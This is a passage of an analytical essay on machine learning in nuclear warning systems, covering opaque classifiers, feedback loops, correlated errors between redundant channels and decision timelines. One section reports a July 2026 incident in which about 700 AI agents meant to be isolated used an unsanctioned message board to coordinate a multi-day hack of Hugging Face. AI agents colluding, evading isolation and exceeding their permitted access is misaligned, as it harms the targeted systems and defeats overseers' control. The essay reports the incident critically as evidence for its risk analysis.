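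Engineers then stopped the moon's echoes from reaching the computer. According to Ray, more false alarms followed, caused by vehicles driving near the radar reflectors, signal generators that maintenance crews used on the receivers, and satellites and their fragments. Engineers found each cause and dealt with it separately. For example, they fitted suppression kits to the vehicles, and in July 1961 they installed a modification that kept satellites from triggering alarms.

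The officers recovered in 1960 because they could see that the impact predictions were missing, and the engineers could fix the problem with a filter that screened out only the moon. A learned component can make an error harder to recognize and harder to fix.

### Perrow's signs of complexity, one at a time

Of Perrow's signs of interactive complexity, machine learning adds most to the limited understanding of some processes, which he found in chemical plants. Engineers know how well a classifier performs on examples like those in its training data. On other inputs, its behavior can change abruptly without any warning in the output, because a typical classifier divides its confidence among its labels, and none of them means "unlike anything in training". Williams and Yampolskiy cite experiments in which changing a single pixel made an image classifier give the wrong answer. One explanation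 they report is that classifiers use patterns that help predict the label but that people can't see. Engineers can train a model to ignore those patterns, but this makes it less accurate.

Officers already rely on indirect information, inferring an attack from heat and radar echoes, and a fusion model adds another inference. If it gives a single figure of 90 percent, an officer can't tell whether the satellites and the radar agree or one strong reading has outweighed everything else. If Thule's computer had displayed only a combined score, the officers might not have noticed that it had predicted no impacts. Designers can largely avoid this problem by showing what each sensor contributed.

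Perrow also looked for controls whose settings affect each other. With a learned model, operators may not notice any change in this respect, but the engineers who maintain it will. Retraining a classifier on examples of the moon adjusts internal settings that it also uses for missiles, so its answers may change for unrelated objects. The engineers then have to repeat all their tests. They could instead leave the classifier alone and put a moon filter in front of it, like the one their predecessors used in 1960.

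A model that serves several command posts or interprets several sensors is a common-mode connection, like the multiplexer that failed in 1980. Its errors can reach channels that are supposed to check each other.

Unfamiliar feedback loops become more likely when one model's output becomes another's input, especially when the result returns to the first model. Retraining can create a slower loop. If engineers train a model's next version on its past alerts, the new version learns to reproduce any mistakes that analysts overlooked.

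Williams and Yampolskiy describe an older problem with adaptive controllers, which keep adjusting themselves to the equipment they run. Such a controller could work normally for a long time and then suddenly begin to oscillate, which engineers called bursting. During the quiet period its inputs had varied too little to determine its internal settings, so the settings drifted. Unlike a model with fixed settings, a warning model that kept learning in peacetime might be vulnerable in the same way, because almost all of its data would come from quiet days.

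Physical closeness is the sign of interactive complexity that software affects least. The vehicles at Thule disturbed the radar because they drove near it, and adding a classifier would not change that. Language models have a rough equivalent, since a sentence in one document can change how the model summarizes another document it processes at the same time.

A single classifier with fixed settings mainly makes a system harder to understand, whereas a chain of models can add to nearly all of Perrow's signs of interactive complexity.

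### An unfamiliar heat source passes through three models

Suppose a warning center uses a track classifier, a fusion model, and a language model that writes summaries for commanders. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, when infrared satellite sensors were new, people mistook a fire at a broken gas pipeline for an enemy laser jamming the sensor. In a hypothetical example, a gas pipeline bursts and burns under broken cloud. The bright spot seems to shift as the clouds move, and the tracking software joins the readings into a short track. The classifier has labels for missiles, aircraft, sunlight and ordinary fires. The track doesn't closely match any of them, but it is bright and seems to move fast, so the classifier gives "missile" a score of 0.93.

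The fusion model combines evidence by multiplying odds, using Bayes' rule. It starts from odds of 1 to 1,000 that a new track of this kind is a missile. In tests, 90 percent of missiles received a score this high, compared with 0.1 percent of other objects, so the model multiplies the odds by 900. Intelligence analysts have reported that an adversary's mobile launchers have left their garrisons. The model treats such a report as five times as likely before an attack as at other times, so it multiplies the odds by 5. The radar has detected nothing, but a real missile would still be below its horizon, so the lack of a detection leaves the odds unchanged. The final odds are 4.5 to 1, a probability of 82 percent that the track is a missile.

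The factor of 900 applied to the objects in the tests but not to this fire. If the classifier scores such fires as highly as missiles, the score can't distinguish them, and the factor should be 1. The odds would then be 5 to 1,000, a probability of about half a percent.

The language model summarizes the 82 percent as a probable missile launch, assessed with high confidence and consistent with recent launcher movements. The summary omits that the radar had not detected a launch and that one sensor supplied nearly all the evidence. If the summary is then saved to the database that supplies the fusion model's intelligence reports, the fusion model counts it as a new report, multiplies the odds by 5 again, and arrives at 96 percent.

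No component has failed in the ordinary sense. The classifier's mistake closely resembles the moonrise alarm, because in both cases the designers had overlooked a type of object. The rise from 82 to 96 percent is more like the interactions Perrow had in mind. Nobody planned for the system to use its own output as evidence, and an officer who has only the briefing can't tell that it did.

Williams and Yampolskiy list four things that determine whether people can step in before an accident: the delay before an output takes effect, how much of the system's state they can observe, how closely they are watching, and whether they can correct the problem. Here, the officer can easily correct the problem if policy allows time to wait for the radar to find nothing. The weak point is how much the officer can observe. A briefing that listed each sensor separately and gave the origin of every report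 would reveal both errors. The Defense Innovation Unit has asked for a record of data sources in its planned missile-tracking software, a sensible safeguard against such a loop.

### A larger system on paper

In *Technology and tactics*, Assaad and Williams (2026) examine a more ambitious hypothetical system that would help leaders decide whether to use force. Both are engineers at the Australian National University, and they know of no such system in use, except indirectly through intelligence work.

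In one design, a first set of models searches data from a wide network of sensors for departures from peacetime conditions, and a second looks for outliers in intelligence data, media reports and transcripts. Both contribute to a threat analysis, which goes to the decision-maker and to a third set of models that suggests strategies. Part of this third set tracks an adversary's movements, and it relies on peacetime data that people labeled for civilian purposes. In a crisis, the adversary may well act in ways this data doesn't cover. The system could then misjudge where forces are and where they will go next, and recommend a plan based on that error. Nobody could test the plan realistically before a leader had to act on it.

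Sensor readings may arrive within seconds, while reports handled by people may take hours or days. The threat analysis can therefore combine data from different times and describe a situation that never existed. The Defense Innovation Unit's requirement to display data within seconds of its arrival doesn't solve this problem, because a report can already be old when it arrives.

Assaad and Williams distinguish three kinds of complexity. Interactive and nonlinear complexity comes from linked components, because errors can spread between them in ways that are hard to trace. Software complexity comes from learned, probabilistic programs whose outputs people can't fully predict or explain. Dynamic complexity comes from the speed and scale at which AI is developing and spreading, and from the data AI systems use, such as a mixture of old and new reports.

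The paper defines interactive complexity more broadly than Perrow does because it ties complexity to the number of components. Every added model increases complexity in this sense, but Perrow would ask whether the model created links that people couldn't see or follow. The paper argues from engineering principles, without an experiment or an operating record, so it helps engineers decide where to look for unplanned interactions but doesn't show how common they are. Its most practical recommendation is a safety review that can end in a decision not to proceed and that specifies in advance which events require a new review. Retraining a model or connecting a new data source would be obvious events to include.

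### How AI outside NC3 can affect nuclear decisions

A safety review of NC3 would miss models used outside NC3. Shanahan argues that AI in intelligence, surveillance and conventional weapon systems will influence nuclear decisions indirectly, and that the people making those decisions may not know it. For instance, an analyst might use a language model to summarize reports for a purpose unrelated to nuclear weapons, and a colleague might later copy the conclusion into a nuclear planning document without mentioning its source. The report about launchers in the pipeline example could have started that way.

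Shanahan thinks language models are arguably a more immediate risk than they seem, because they appear so distant from nuclear command. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, and to map how AI in other systems could affect nuclear decisions. The mapping would be a large job, since the Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems. Shanahan also says that no current model or simulation captures how the whole enterprise would behave in a real crisis.

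The strength of his argument is that it doesn't depend on any government putting AI into NC3. A promise to keep humans in control of the launch decision wouldn't prevent this kind of influence either. But he gives no example of this happening, and bad intelligence could reach presidents by obscure routes long before AI. He concedes that some of the incremental effects may not differ much from past ones. The difference is likely to be greatest where many analysts use the same model, because its mistakes could then appear in several reports that seem to confirm one another.

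Disclosure is a remedy that takes little effort, and it would help even if Shanahan overestimates the danger. But it would be hard to enforce once language models are part of ordinary office software.

### What interacting AI agents have done

Research on interacting AI systems covers a much wider range of failures than a chain of classifiers could produce. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) divides them into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and names seven risk factors, including network effects and emergent agency. One of its case studies concerns falsehoods and bias spreading through a network of AI systems. This case is the closest to missile warning because models can pass along a false statement without pursuing any goals, which conflict and collusion normally involve.

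In July 2026, AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part and together pursued goals that none could have achieved alone.

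Unlike such an agent, a warning classifier can't write messages, run programs or look for a way around a restriction. The incident is therefore poor evidence about classifiers, such as a filter for false missile tracks. It is much better evidence about the agents that Shanahan expects the military to adopt. He thinks it will be far harder to enforce limits on advanced agents than to direct them toward particular tasks, and the incident supports this view.

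The incident also bears on Assaad and Williams's reassurance that an AI system's unpredictability will not exceed the bounds of its purpose and capabilities. For a classifier, those bounds are narrow and nearly identical, because it can do little except classify. But an agent can do many things its developers didn't intend, so its purpose is no guide to how it might misbehave.

### Why a narrow model may be safer than what it replaces

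The strongest argument for learned components applies to narrow models with fixed weights, the internal settings that training produces. Engineers can make such a model always give the same output for the same input, and can test it on every recorded track, every past false alarm and millions of simulated cases before anyone relies on it. If a million independent tests produced no dangerous error, the error rate for similar inputs would be below about 3 in a million, by the same calculation as for the cable settings on the *Enterprise*. Nobody can test a warning officer that thoroughly, and officers also get tired on night shifts and eventually move to other jobs.

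Testers can also search for failures instead of waiting for them. Williams and Yampolskiy describe an experiment by Uesato and colleagues, who trained a system while disturbing its surroundings in the most harmful ways they could find. This exposed failures that random disturbances would rarely have caused, and the researchers used those failures to improve the training.

Hand-written software can also fail on inputs that nobody would have thought to test, as it did at Thule in 1960 with the moon. A learned component is at a disadvantage only if it is more likely to behave badly on unexpected inputs or if its failures are harder to diagnose. Diagnosis probably is harder, but whether learned components fail more often on such inputs depends on the model and on what it replaces. One well-tested classifier could be simpler to manage than a large collection of special filters that engineers added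 after each false alarm.

Anomaly detection, which flags readings that differ from the usual pattern, could also reveal faulty equipment. It would be most useful for gradual faults like the Patriot's growing clock error. A standard error check would have been enough to catch the corrupted messages of 1980.

The same technique can flag inputs that a classifier wasn't trained to handle, such as the burning pipeline. But the first missiles of a real nuclear attack might look just as unusual, so letting software discard flagged inputs would be dangerous. The software should instead alert officers not to rely on the classifier's score and to look at the sensor readings directly.

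Automation can remove manual steps in which people make mistakes, such as the altitude comparisons on the *Vincennes*. Software could also mark exercise data and keep it out of live displays, which might have prevented the alarm of November 1979. Ordinary rule-based software can do both, so these safety gains don't justify a learned component.

Together, these arguments make a good case for a narrow classifier whose output officers can compare with the original sensor data. The case is weaker for a fusion model that replaces the separate readings, because officers can no longer make that comparison. The arguments give little support to a language model that writes the briefing, because no set of tests could cover the range of things it might write.

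### Is the opacity permanent?

Much of this would matter less if people could find out why a model gave a particular answer. Some results suggest that they can make progress without understanding every internal setting. Williams and Yampolskiy describe Pandora, a tool that Nushi and colleagues built for image-captioning software. The software was a chain of three models, one to detect objects, one to write candidate captions and one to rank them. Pandora used a decision tree, a series of simple questions that a person can read, to predict what kind of error the chain would make, including errors that arose when small mistakes in different models added up. A similar tool might have warned officers that their three models tended to go wrong on inputs like the pipeline fire.

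Das and colleagues trained a model to explain in plain language why a simulated household robot had failed at a task. Its explanations were about 90 percent accurate and helped inexperienced users correct the failure, particularly when they included the context.

Both results are at least five years old, and neither comes from a setting like missile warning. They show that opacity is a matter of degree and that outside tools can reduce it. Pandora had to be trained on examples of the captioning software's failures. A warning center could collect examples of failures on false alarms and test launches, but it would have none from a real attack.

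An explanation tool is also one more component that can fail. Williams and Yampolskiy point to two pressure gauges at Three Mile Island whose conflicting readings added to the operators' confusion. In their view, an AI that reports only that something has gone wrong is easier to fix than one that gives a misleading reason. They also cite experiments on patients whose brain hemispheres had been separated, in which the left hemisphere confidently produced false explanations for what the right one had done. A language model's explanations should be treated with the same suspicion, because they may sound right without describing how the model reached its answer. Warning officers would gain more from a tool that flags when a model is likely to be wrong, provided they can still see the readings from each sensor.

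## Do redundant warning channels stay independent when they share models or data?

A burning pipeline can mislead an infrared satellite, but it gives a radar nothing to track. Dual phenomenology depends on such differences between sensors. A common-mode failure would defeat it by misleading both sensors at once, as an accident with the armed bomber over Thule could have misled three sources.

Suppose one channel gives a false alarm with probability p1 on a given occasion and the other with probability p2. If their errors are independent, both give a false alarm with probability p1·p2. In general, the probability is

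P(both) = p1·p2 + ρ·√[p1(1−p1)·p2(1−p2)]

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between the two channels' false alarms. It is 0 if the false alarms are independent and 1 if they always occur together. If both channels have the same small false-alarm rate, ρ is roughly the chance that the second channel gives a false alarm when the first does.

Reliability engineers often use a simpler version, the beta-factor model. They assume that a fraction β of each channel's failures comes from causes that disable both channels at once, and that the remaining failures are independent. If each channel fails with probability p, the chance of a joint failure is about βp + (1−β)²p². For rare failures, β and ρ are nearly interchangeable. Engineers can estimate β from past failures by counting how many had a cause that also disabled the other channel. If there have been few failures, or the equipment is new, they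 have to rely largely on judgment.

### What a double alarm is worth

In this illustrative example, each channel gives a false alarm on one occasion in a thousand and detects 99 percent of real attacks. Detections are independent across channels. The chance of an attack before any alarm is one in a million.

In a million such occasions, we would expect one real attack, which both channels would very probably detect. If their errors are independent, we would also expect one joint false alarm, so a double alarm is about as likely to be real as false. With ρ = 0.1, we would expect about a hundred joint false alarms for every real attack, so a double alarm would mean only about a 1 percent chance of attack.

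| Correlation ρ | Chance of a joint false alarm | Chance that a double alarm means an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 50% |
| 0.001 | 1 in 500,000 | 33% |
| 0.01 | 1 in 91,000 | 8% |
| 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |

Fusion software can badly overstate the chance of an attack if it treats correlated channels as independent. The first alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 990, which is 0.99 divided by 0.001. An independent second alarm would multiply them by 990 again, but with ρ = 0.1 the second alarm should multiply them by only about 10. Software that assumes independence would display a 50 percent chance of attack when the right figure was 1 percent.

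Even a small correlation between channels matters. In this example, if one in a thousand of each channel's false alarms has a shared cause, shared causes produce as many double alarms as coincidence does. When each channel has fewer false alarms, an even smaller shared fraction is enough to match coincidence, because coincidental double alarms become rarer still.

If a crisis had already raised the chance of an attack from one in a million to one in a thousand, a double alarm from independent channels would be false about one time in a thousand. If the channels were correlated at ρ = 0.1, it would be false about one time in eleven.

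Shared errors can also hide a real attack. Suppose a government takes an alarm from either channel seriously. If the channels miss attacks independently, one attack in 10,000 gets past both. A correlation of 0.1 between their misses raises that to about one in 900.

Learned components do not necessarily make double alarms less trustworthy. If they cut each channel's false-alarm rate from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand, a correlation of 0.01 between the channels' false alarms would leave the joint false-alarm rate about the same as with the older, independent channels. A correlation of 0.1 would make it about ten times higher. The case for using learned components in both channels therefore depends on how much they improve accuracy and reduce independence.

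### Ways that two models could come to share an error

Learned components add several new ways for backups to produce the hidden common-mode failures that Sagan warned about:

- Both models could start from the same pretrained model, a general-purpose model that engineers then adapt to a particular task. Experiments in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that errors in such a model carry over into the versions adapted from it.
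- Both could learn from the same simulated attacks. If the designers of the simulation are wrong about how an adversary's missiles would fly, both models learn the same mistake, and there are no recordings of a real attack to correct it. The Defense Innovation Unit counts the ability to generate or use synthetic data as an advantage in bids for its missile-tracking software.
- One contractor could label the training data for both. If its staff mark a certain kind of space launch as hostile, both models will tend to do so.
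- The channels could feed one fusion layer. A fault there affects the final answer even if both channels are right.
- One software update could reach both channels on the same day. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) describes a similar weakness in the North American blackout of 2003, when backup systems failed in the same way as the primary ones because they weren't different enough.
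- An adversary could design one deceptive input that fools both models. Inputs built to fool one model often work on others with similar training. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) cites research on physical attacks that hide an object from a self-driving car's camera and from its lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses.

In the last route, an adversary causes the error deliberately. An adversary who studies both models will look for inputs on which they fail together, so a low correlation between their errors in ordinary testing is little reassurance.

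### Programs that people wrote separately

Engineers have long duplicated hardware because two parts seldom wear out at the same time. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that it isn't obvious duplicate software gives the same protection. Programs fail because of design mistakes, and two designers can make the same mistake.

In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson used a problem from missile defense to test whether separately written programs fail independently. Their paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, describes how 27 students at two universities each wrote their own version of the same program without discussing it with one another. The program had to read simulated radar echoes, check them against 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor.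 Each version had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random cases and counted any difference from a heavily tested reference program as a failure.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right in 99 percent of cases. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together in about 127 cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Two or more actually failed together in 1,255 cases, including two in which eight programs failed at once.

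Early analysis showed that the shared faults involved programs from both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer when a computer works with limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points can form a straight line in two ways, with an angle of zero or of 180 degrees. The most experienced real-time programmer made several mistakes that others also made. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes on the same parts.

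The programs were short, most of the students had little professional experience, and they all worked on the same problem. Some supporters of the multi-version method attacked the experiment, and the two researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accusing these critics of inaccuracies. Their own conclusion was only that calculations assuming independence may overstate the reliability of several versions, not that having several versions is useless.

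Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. They used the original specification and 69 combinations of coding tool, language model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests. If these programs had failed independently, about 115 joint failures would have been expected in a million cases, but there were 429. Most of the faulty programs made the same geometric mistake. They drew a circle through three points where the specification called for the smallest circle containing them, which is not always the same circle. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs from several companies' tools.

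Redundancy still reduced failures when Ron and colleagues tested every possible group of three programs by majority vote. The average number of failures per million cases fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group failed 419 times. The joint failures within each programming language also numbered 419, so voting seems to have removed the individual mistakes and left the shared one.

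The experiment used ordinary programs with code that people can read, so it is only indirect evidence about learned classifiers. It is more directly relevant to a government that has AI tools write the conventional software for both channels.

### Do learned models make the same mistakes?

Different language models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with a third if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a second set of 12,032 questions, pairs drawn from 349 models agreed on 42 percent of their joint errors, compared with 13 percent by chance.

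Pairs of models from the same company agreed somewhat more often, as did pairs with the same basic architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to more than 99 percent of the questions they both got wrong.

The random baseline exaggerates the effect somewhat, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others and even independent models would tend to choose the same ones. The 60 percent measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so it is not a value of ρ, which depends on how often both are wrong on the same occasion. If two models decide only between "missile" and "not missile", they always agree when both are wrong, because there is only one wrong answer.

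Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that comes closer to what a warning system needs. Two independent models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of questions, so raw agreement makes accurate models look alike. The measure corrects for this:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

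Goel and colleagues measured how similar language models' mistakes are, using a score that is 0 for independent models and rises as their mistakes overlap. The score also accounts for the probability each model gives to each answer. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. The more capable models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions did not explain much of this trend, and a preliminary analysis suggested that changing the architecture may not be enough to reverse it.

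Both studies used multiple-choice questions and models that are now at least a year and a half old. They are strong evidence against using two language models to check each other's intelligence summaries, but weaker evidence about narrow classifiers, which developers can train on separate data that never appeared on the web.

Research on images is closer to missile warning. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) tested 17 models that answer questions about pictures. On the main set of 20,001 questions, the correlation between two models' results averaged 0.67 within a model family and 0.53 across families. He calculated that the 17 models were statistically equivalent to about three independent voters. This is a preprint by a single researcher, but others have found a similar pattern.

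Adding more channels can't fully make up for correlation between them. Under a standard formula, if every pair has correlation ρ, n channels are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Five channels with a correlation of 0.67 count as about 1.4 independent channels, and even a thousand with a correlation of 0.5 count as fewer than two.

In a small experiment for *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) trained pairs of image classifiers and varied what each pair had in common. On handwritten letters, two networks that shared training data had an error correlation of about 0.71. Giving them separate data reduced it to about 0.58. Changing the architecture or the random starting values made almost no difference. At 0.58, both networks would misread the same letter about 6 percent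 of the time, compared with about 1 percent if their errors were independent.

Gottschalk and colleagues also sorted the images by how confident the two networks were. The correlation fell to between 0.25 and 0.45 for the images on which the networks were least confident, and was close to 1 for those on which they were most confident. The confident errors were probably few, and some may have come from mislabeled images. Even so, a warning officer would be most inclined to believe two models that agree when both are confident, and in this experiment their errors overlapped most in those cases.

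The networks were simple and wrong much more often than any warning sensor could be, so the exact correlations, including the 0.58 figure, don't apply to missile warning.

### How much independence infrared and radar would keep

None of these experiments compared an infrared model with a radar model, and there are good reasons to expect lower correlations from such a pair. A shadow in a photograph can cause the same error in two models that process it, but an infrared model and a radar model receive different measurements of an object, usually at different times.

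Gottschalk and colleagues found some support for this in a toy experiment. Networks given views of three-dimensional digits from different directions made less correlated errors than networks that differed only in training or architecture, though the errors were still too correlated to give the full benefit of independence. But these were views of the same shape, and heat and radar echoes differ from each other much more than those views did.

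Self-driving cars offer a closer comparison because they combine cameras, lidar and radar. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) divides the faults of these sensors into hardware, environmental, calibration, software and combined faults. Bad weather and poor light affect cameras far more than radar, so combining sensors based on different physics protects well against them. It protects less well against a clock error that misaligns data from several sensors, or a fault in software they share. Possenti and colleagues note that public datasets on adverse driving conditions mostly cover weather and that there is little research on simultaneous faults, so engineers know least about the faults most likely to defeat redundancy.

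Physical differences between sensors also give no protection when both sensors detect an object correctly but both models misinterpret it. A rocket carrying a scientific instrument has a hot plume and a solid body, so satellites and radar should both detect it. Officers need to know whether it is an attack. If both models were trained on the same simulation, in which every rocket on such a path was hostile, both could give the same wrong answer from accurate measurements. The errors of separate infrared and radar models would probably be most correlated for real rockets.

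Separate models may well keep much of their sensors' independence until their outputs are combined. If a single model combines them, it can lose that independence by misinterpreting the combined data or by counting related evidence twice. In 1980, officers could dismiss false numbers from a faulty chip by checking the satellites and radars. Officers would lose that check if a fused estimate replaced the separate readings on their screens.

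Keeping "much of the independence" may still not be enough. In the worked example, a correlation of 0.01 would be excellent by the standards of any of the learned models in these experiments, yet with it a double alarm indicates only an 8 percent chance of attack, down from 50 percent.

### What each remedy costs

Training the two models on different data is the best-supported remedy. In the experiment by Gottschalk and colleagues, it reduced shared errors more than changing the architecture did, but the networks' accuracy also fell, from about 91 to 90 percent on handwritten letters and from about 72 to 66 percent on small color photographs. For missile warning, using different data would mean paying two teams to build separate attack simulations. Both teams would probably use the same intelligence about the adversary's missiles, so the models would still share some errors.

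The researchers also tried training networks with a penalty for making the same mistakes. This could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks less accurate. A warning center would have to trade accuracy in each channel for independence, and calculate whether the trade reduced joint false alarms overall.

On this evidence, using different architectures does little to reduce shared errors, and using different suppliers helps only modestly. In the larger comparison by Kim and colleagues, coming from the same company was associated with about 7 percentage points more agreement on errors, but most of the agreement remained between models from different companies. A second supplier's model may also be worse than the first's. When Bugaud gave each family of models one vote, accuracy rose on questions where one large family had outvoted a correct answer but fell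 on a much larger group of easy questions, and the two effects nearly canceled out.

Cost used to be a strong argument against multiple versions, because producing N independent programs costs about N times as much as producing one (Shape of Code). Coding agents have made the programs much cheaper to write, but each version must still be certified, secured and maintained, which is likely to be expensive in a nuclear system.

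A channel without machine learning would probably add more independence than a second learned model. It could apply hand-written rules to the radar data, with a person checking the original readings. There is some evidence that people and models make different mistakes. In *LAION-C* (2025), a test of image classifiers on heavily distorted pictures, the overlap between human and model errors was between 0.15 and 0.45, where 1 is complete overlap. That overlap is not negligible, and people looking at pictures are only loosely comparable to officers reading radar tracks.

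Such a channel would require maintaining older software and keeping staff who can interpret the raw data, and it might produce more false alarms than a learned one. Hand-written rules also have blind spots, as the 1960 false alarm caused by the rising moon showed. The reason to keep them is that a mistake in a training set is unlikely to appear in rules that engineers wrote without using that data.

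Some precautions are much cheaper. Officials could install an update in one channel and watch it for several weeks before installing it in the other, although this would leave known faults in the second channel a little longer. They could also require suppliers to disclose their pretrained models, simulations and labeling contractors, then look for any that the channels share. The Defense Innovation Unit already asks bidders to document their training data and to let users upgrade components independently, which would make both precautions easier.

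Testing can show that two channels' errors are highly correlated, but it can hardly prove that the correlation is very low. By the calculation used for the cable settings on the *Enterprise*, a center would need about three million independent trials without a joint false alarm to show that the rate is below one in a million. Gottschalk and colleagues calculated that proving the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly, so assuming independence saves no work if someone has to verify the assumption. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, reached a similar conclusion about separately written programs that have to be extremely reliable. Simulated events could supply the three million trials, but the result would depend on the simulation, which may be the source of the shared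 error.

Designers also have to decide what happens when the channels disagree. Knight and Leveson mention two systems that each ran a pair of programs. On the Airbus A310, a lasting disagreement disconnected the automatic control of the wing flaps, and the crew could land safely without it. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement turned the signals red. Nuclear command under launch on warning has no equally safe response. A government that is prepared to wait can treat disagreement as a reason to do nothing yet, so it can tolerate the disagreements that more independent channels bring.

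## Does AI give decision-makers more time or take it away?

Under launch on warning, a government has very little time to check whether its sensors agree. Faster software could give leaders more time to think, but shorter deadlines or faster enemy missiles could cancel the gain. Whether AI gives leaders more time depends on which steps take up the time now.

### The minutes between launch and impact

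In Hays's first-strike scenario, talks between Russia and NATO have collapsed, Russia has dispersed its mobile missiles, and US satellites pick up ambiguous heat readings before any missile is launched. Hays gives the order of the steps but few times. Blair (2019), in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, gives times for an attack with Russian land-based missiles. The table combines the two accounts, and its last column shows the slack at each step.

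| Minutes after launch | What happens | Slack now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the rocket's heat and alert the warning teams | The rocket burns for 4 to 7 minutes, so more readings follow |
| 1–4 | Warning teams assess the data and must report no, medium or high confidence | About three minutes; a report of no confidence stops the process |
| 4–9 | Staff notify the president and connect his advisers | Some, but advisers may miss the call |
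| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president | Almost none |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in flight | An independent check, if anyone waits for it |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates | Seven minutes |
| 17–20 | He proves his identity, and the Pentagon sends the order | Almost none |
| 20–22 | Crews authenticate the order and unlock the missiles | Crews can reject a fake order, but not a mistaken one |
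| 22–27 | US land-based missiles leave their silos | None, because nobody can recall them |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to land | |

The president's briefing ends at minute 10, but the radars may not detect the missiles until minute 15. He could therefore spend five of his seven minutes considering a warning based only on satellite data.

The Congressional Research Service cites analysts who give the president less than 10 minutes to decide whether to launch. Blair told Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A* that the president would have roughly six, and Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, puts it at two or three at best. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Reframing Nuclear De-Alerting Debate Towards Maximizing Presidential Decision Time* gives a much larger figure of 18 to 28 minutes, but this covers both warning and decision. All of these estimates assume that the president wants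 to launch before the warheads land.

Missiles from a submarine near the US coast could arrive in 15 minutes, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*. If the other steps took as long as in Blair's timeline, the briefing would still end at minute 10, and the first US missiles would leave five minutes after the president's decision. Even if he decided instantly, they would leave just as the first warheads landed. Faster assessment would help most against this attack because it eliminates the slack shown in the table. Faster assessment would not help against stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines, which Blair expects the sensors to miss altogether.

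### The case that AI adds time

Hays thinks well-designed AI could make warning data clearer and more certain, leaving time for longer conferences with more people. It could do this by dismissing false tracks early or reaching a firm assessment sooner. Agahi writes that AI could also compare the heat of a suspected launch with the recorded signatures of known missiles.

The timeline limits how much time software can save. Software can shorten the three minutes of assessment and perhaps the briefing, but radar still can't detect a missile until it rises above the horizon, and much of the five minutes before the briefing goes to reaching people by telephone.

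Decision-makers may have more time if warning comes before the launch. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden et al., 2019), a study ordered by Congress, recommends better "pre-tactical" warning, meaning signs that an adversary is preparing to attack. During the Cold War, watch teams tracked the routine behavior of Soviet nuclear forces every day, and the study finds that this practice has since declined. Software that learned the routine and flagged departures from it could give leaders hours to gather their advisers and disperse bombers. It could also produce false alarms, but leaders would not have to respond to them within minutes.

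Chambers and colleagues also want better displays, because a president would probably learn about an attack by voice or video conference, with fewer visual aids than he gets for a hurricane. A clear display could help him make better use of the seven minutes, though it wouldn't give him more time.

### The case that AI takes time away

Hays also warns that, by speeding up the process, automation could lead officials to act before data from the confirming sensors arrives. Elsewhere in the military, AI is often meant to help forces act faster than the enemy can decide. The Pentagon's program for linking sensors, commanders and weapons across the services has this aim. It is meant for conventional war, but Hays considers its core tools directly relevant to nuclear forces.

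Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, applies Perrow's ideas to military command and describes machine-learning algorithms as tightly coupled in themselves. This goes too far, because coupling depends on whether an algorithm's output automatically triggers the next step, however fast or slow the algorithm is. Even a fast classifier is loosely coupled to everything that follows if its output waits on a screen until an officer has examined it. Johnson argues more persuasively that the line between a machine's analysis and a human's decision will blur. If software assesses the threat, ranks the options and estimates the casualties, it may largely determine the decision that a president formally makes.

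### Where two saved minutes would go

Suppose AI lets the warning teams report at minute 2 instead of minute 4, and every later step takes as long as before. The briefing can then end at minute 8 instead of minute 10. How much this helps decision-makers depends on what else changes.

| Use of the two minutes | The president deliberates | Time left if radar detects the missiles at minute 15 |
|---|---|---|
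| No AI, as now | Minutes 10–17 (7 minutes) | 2 minutes |
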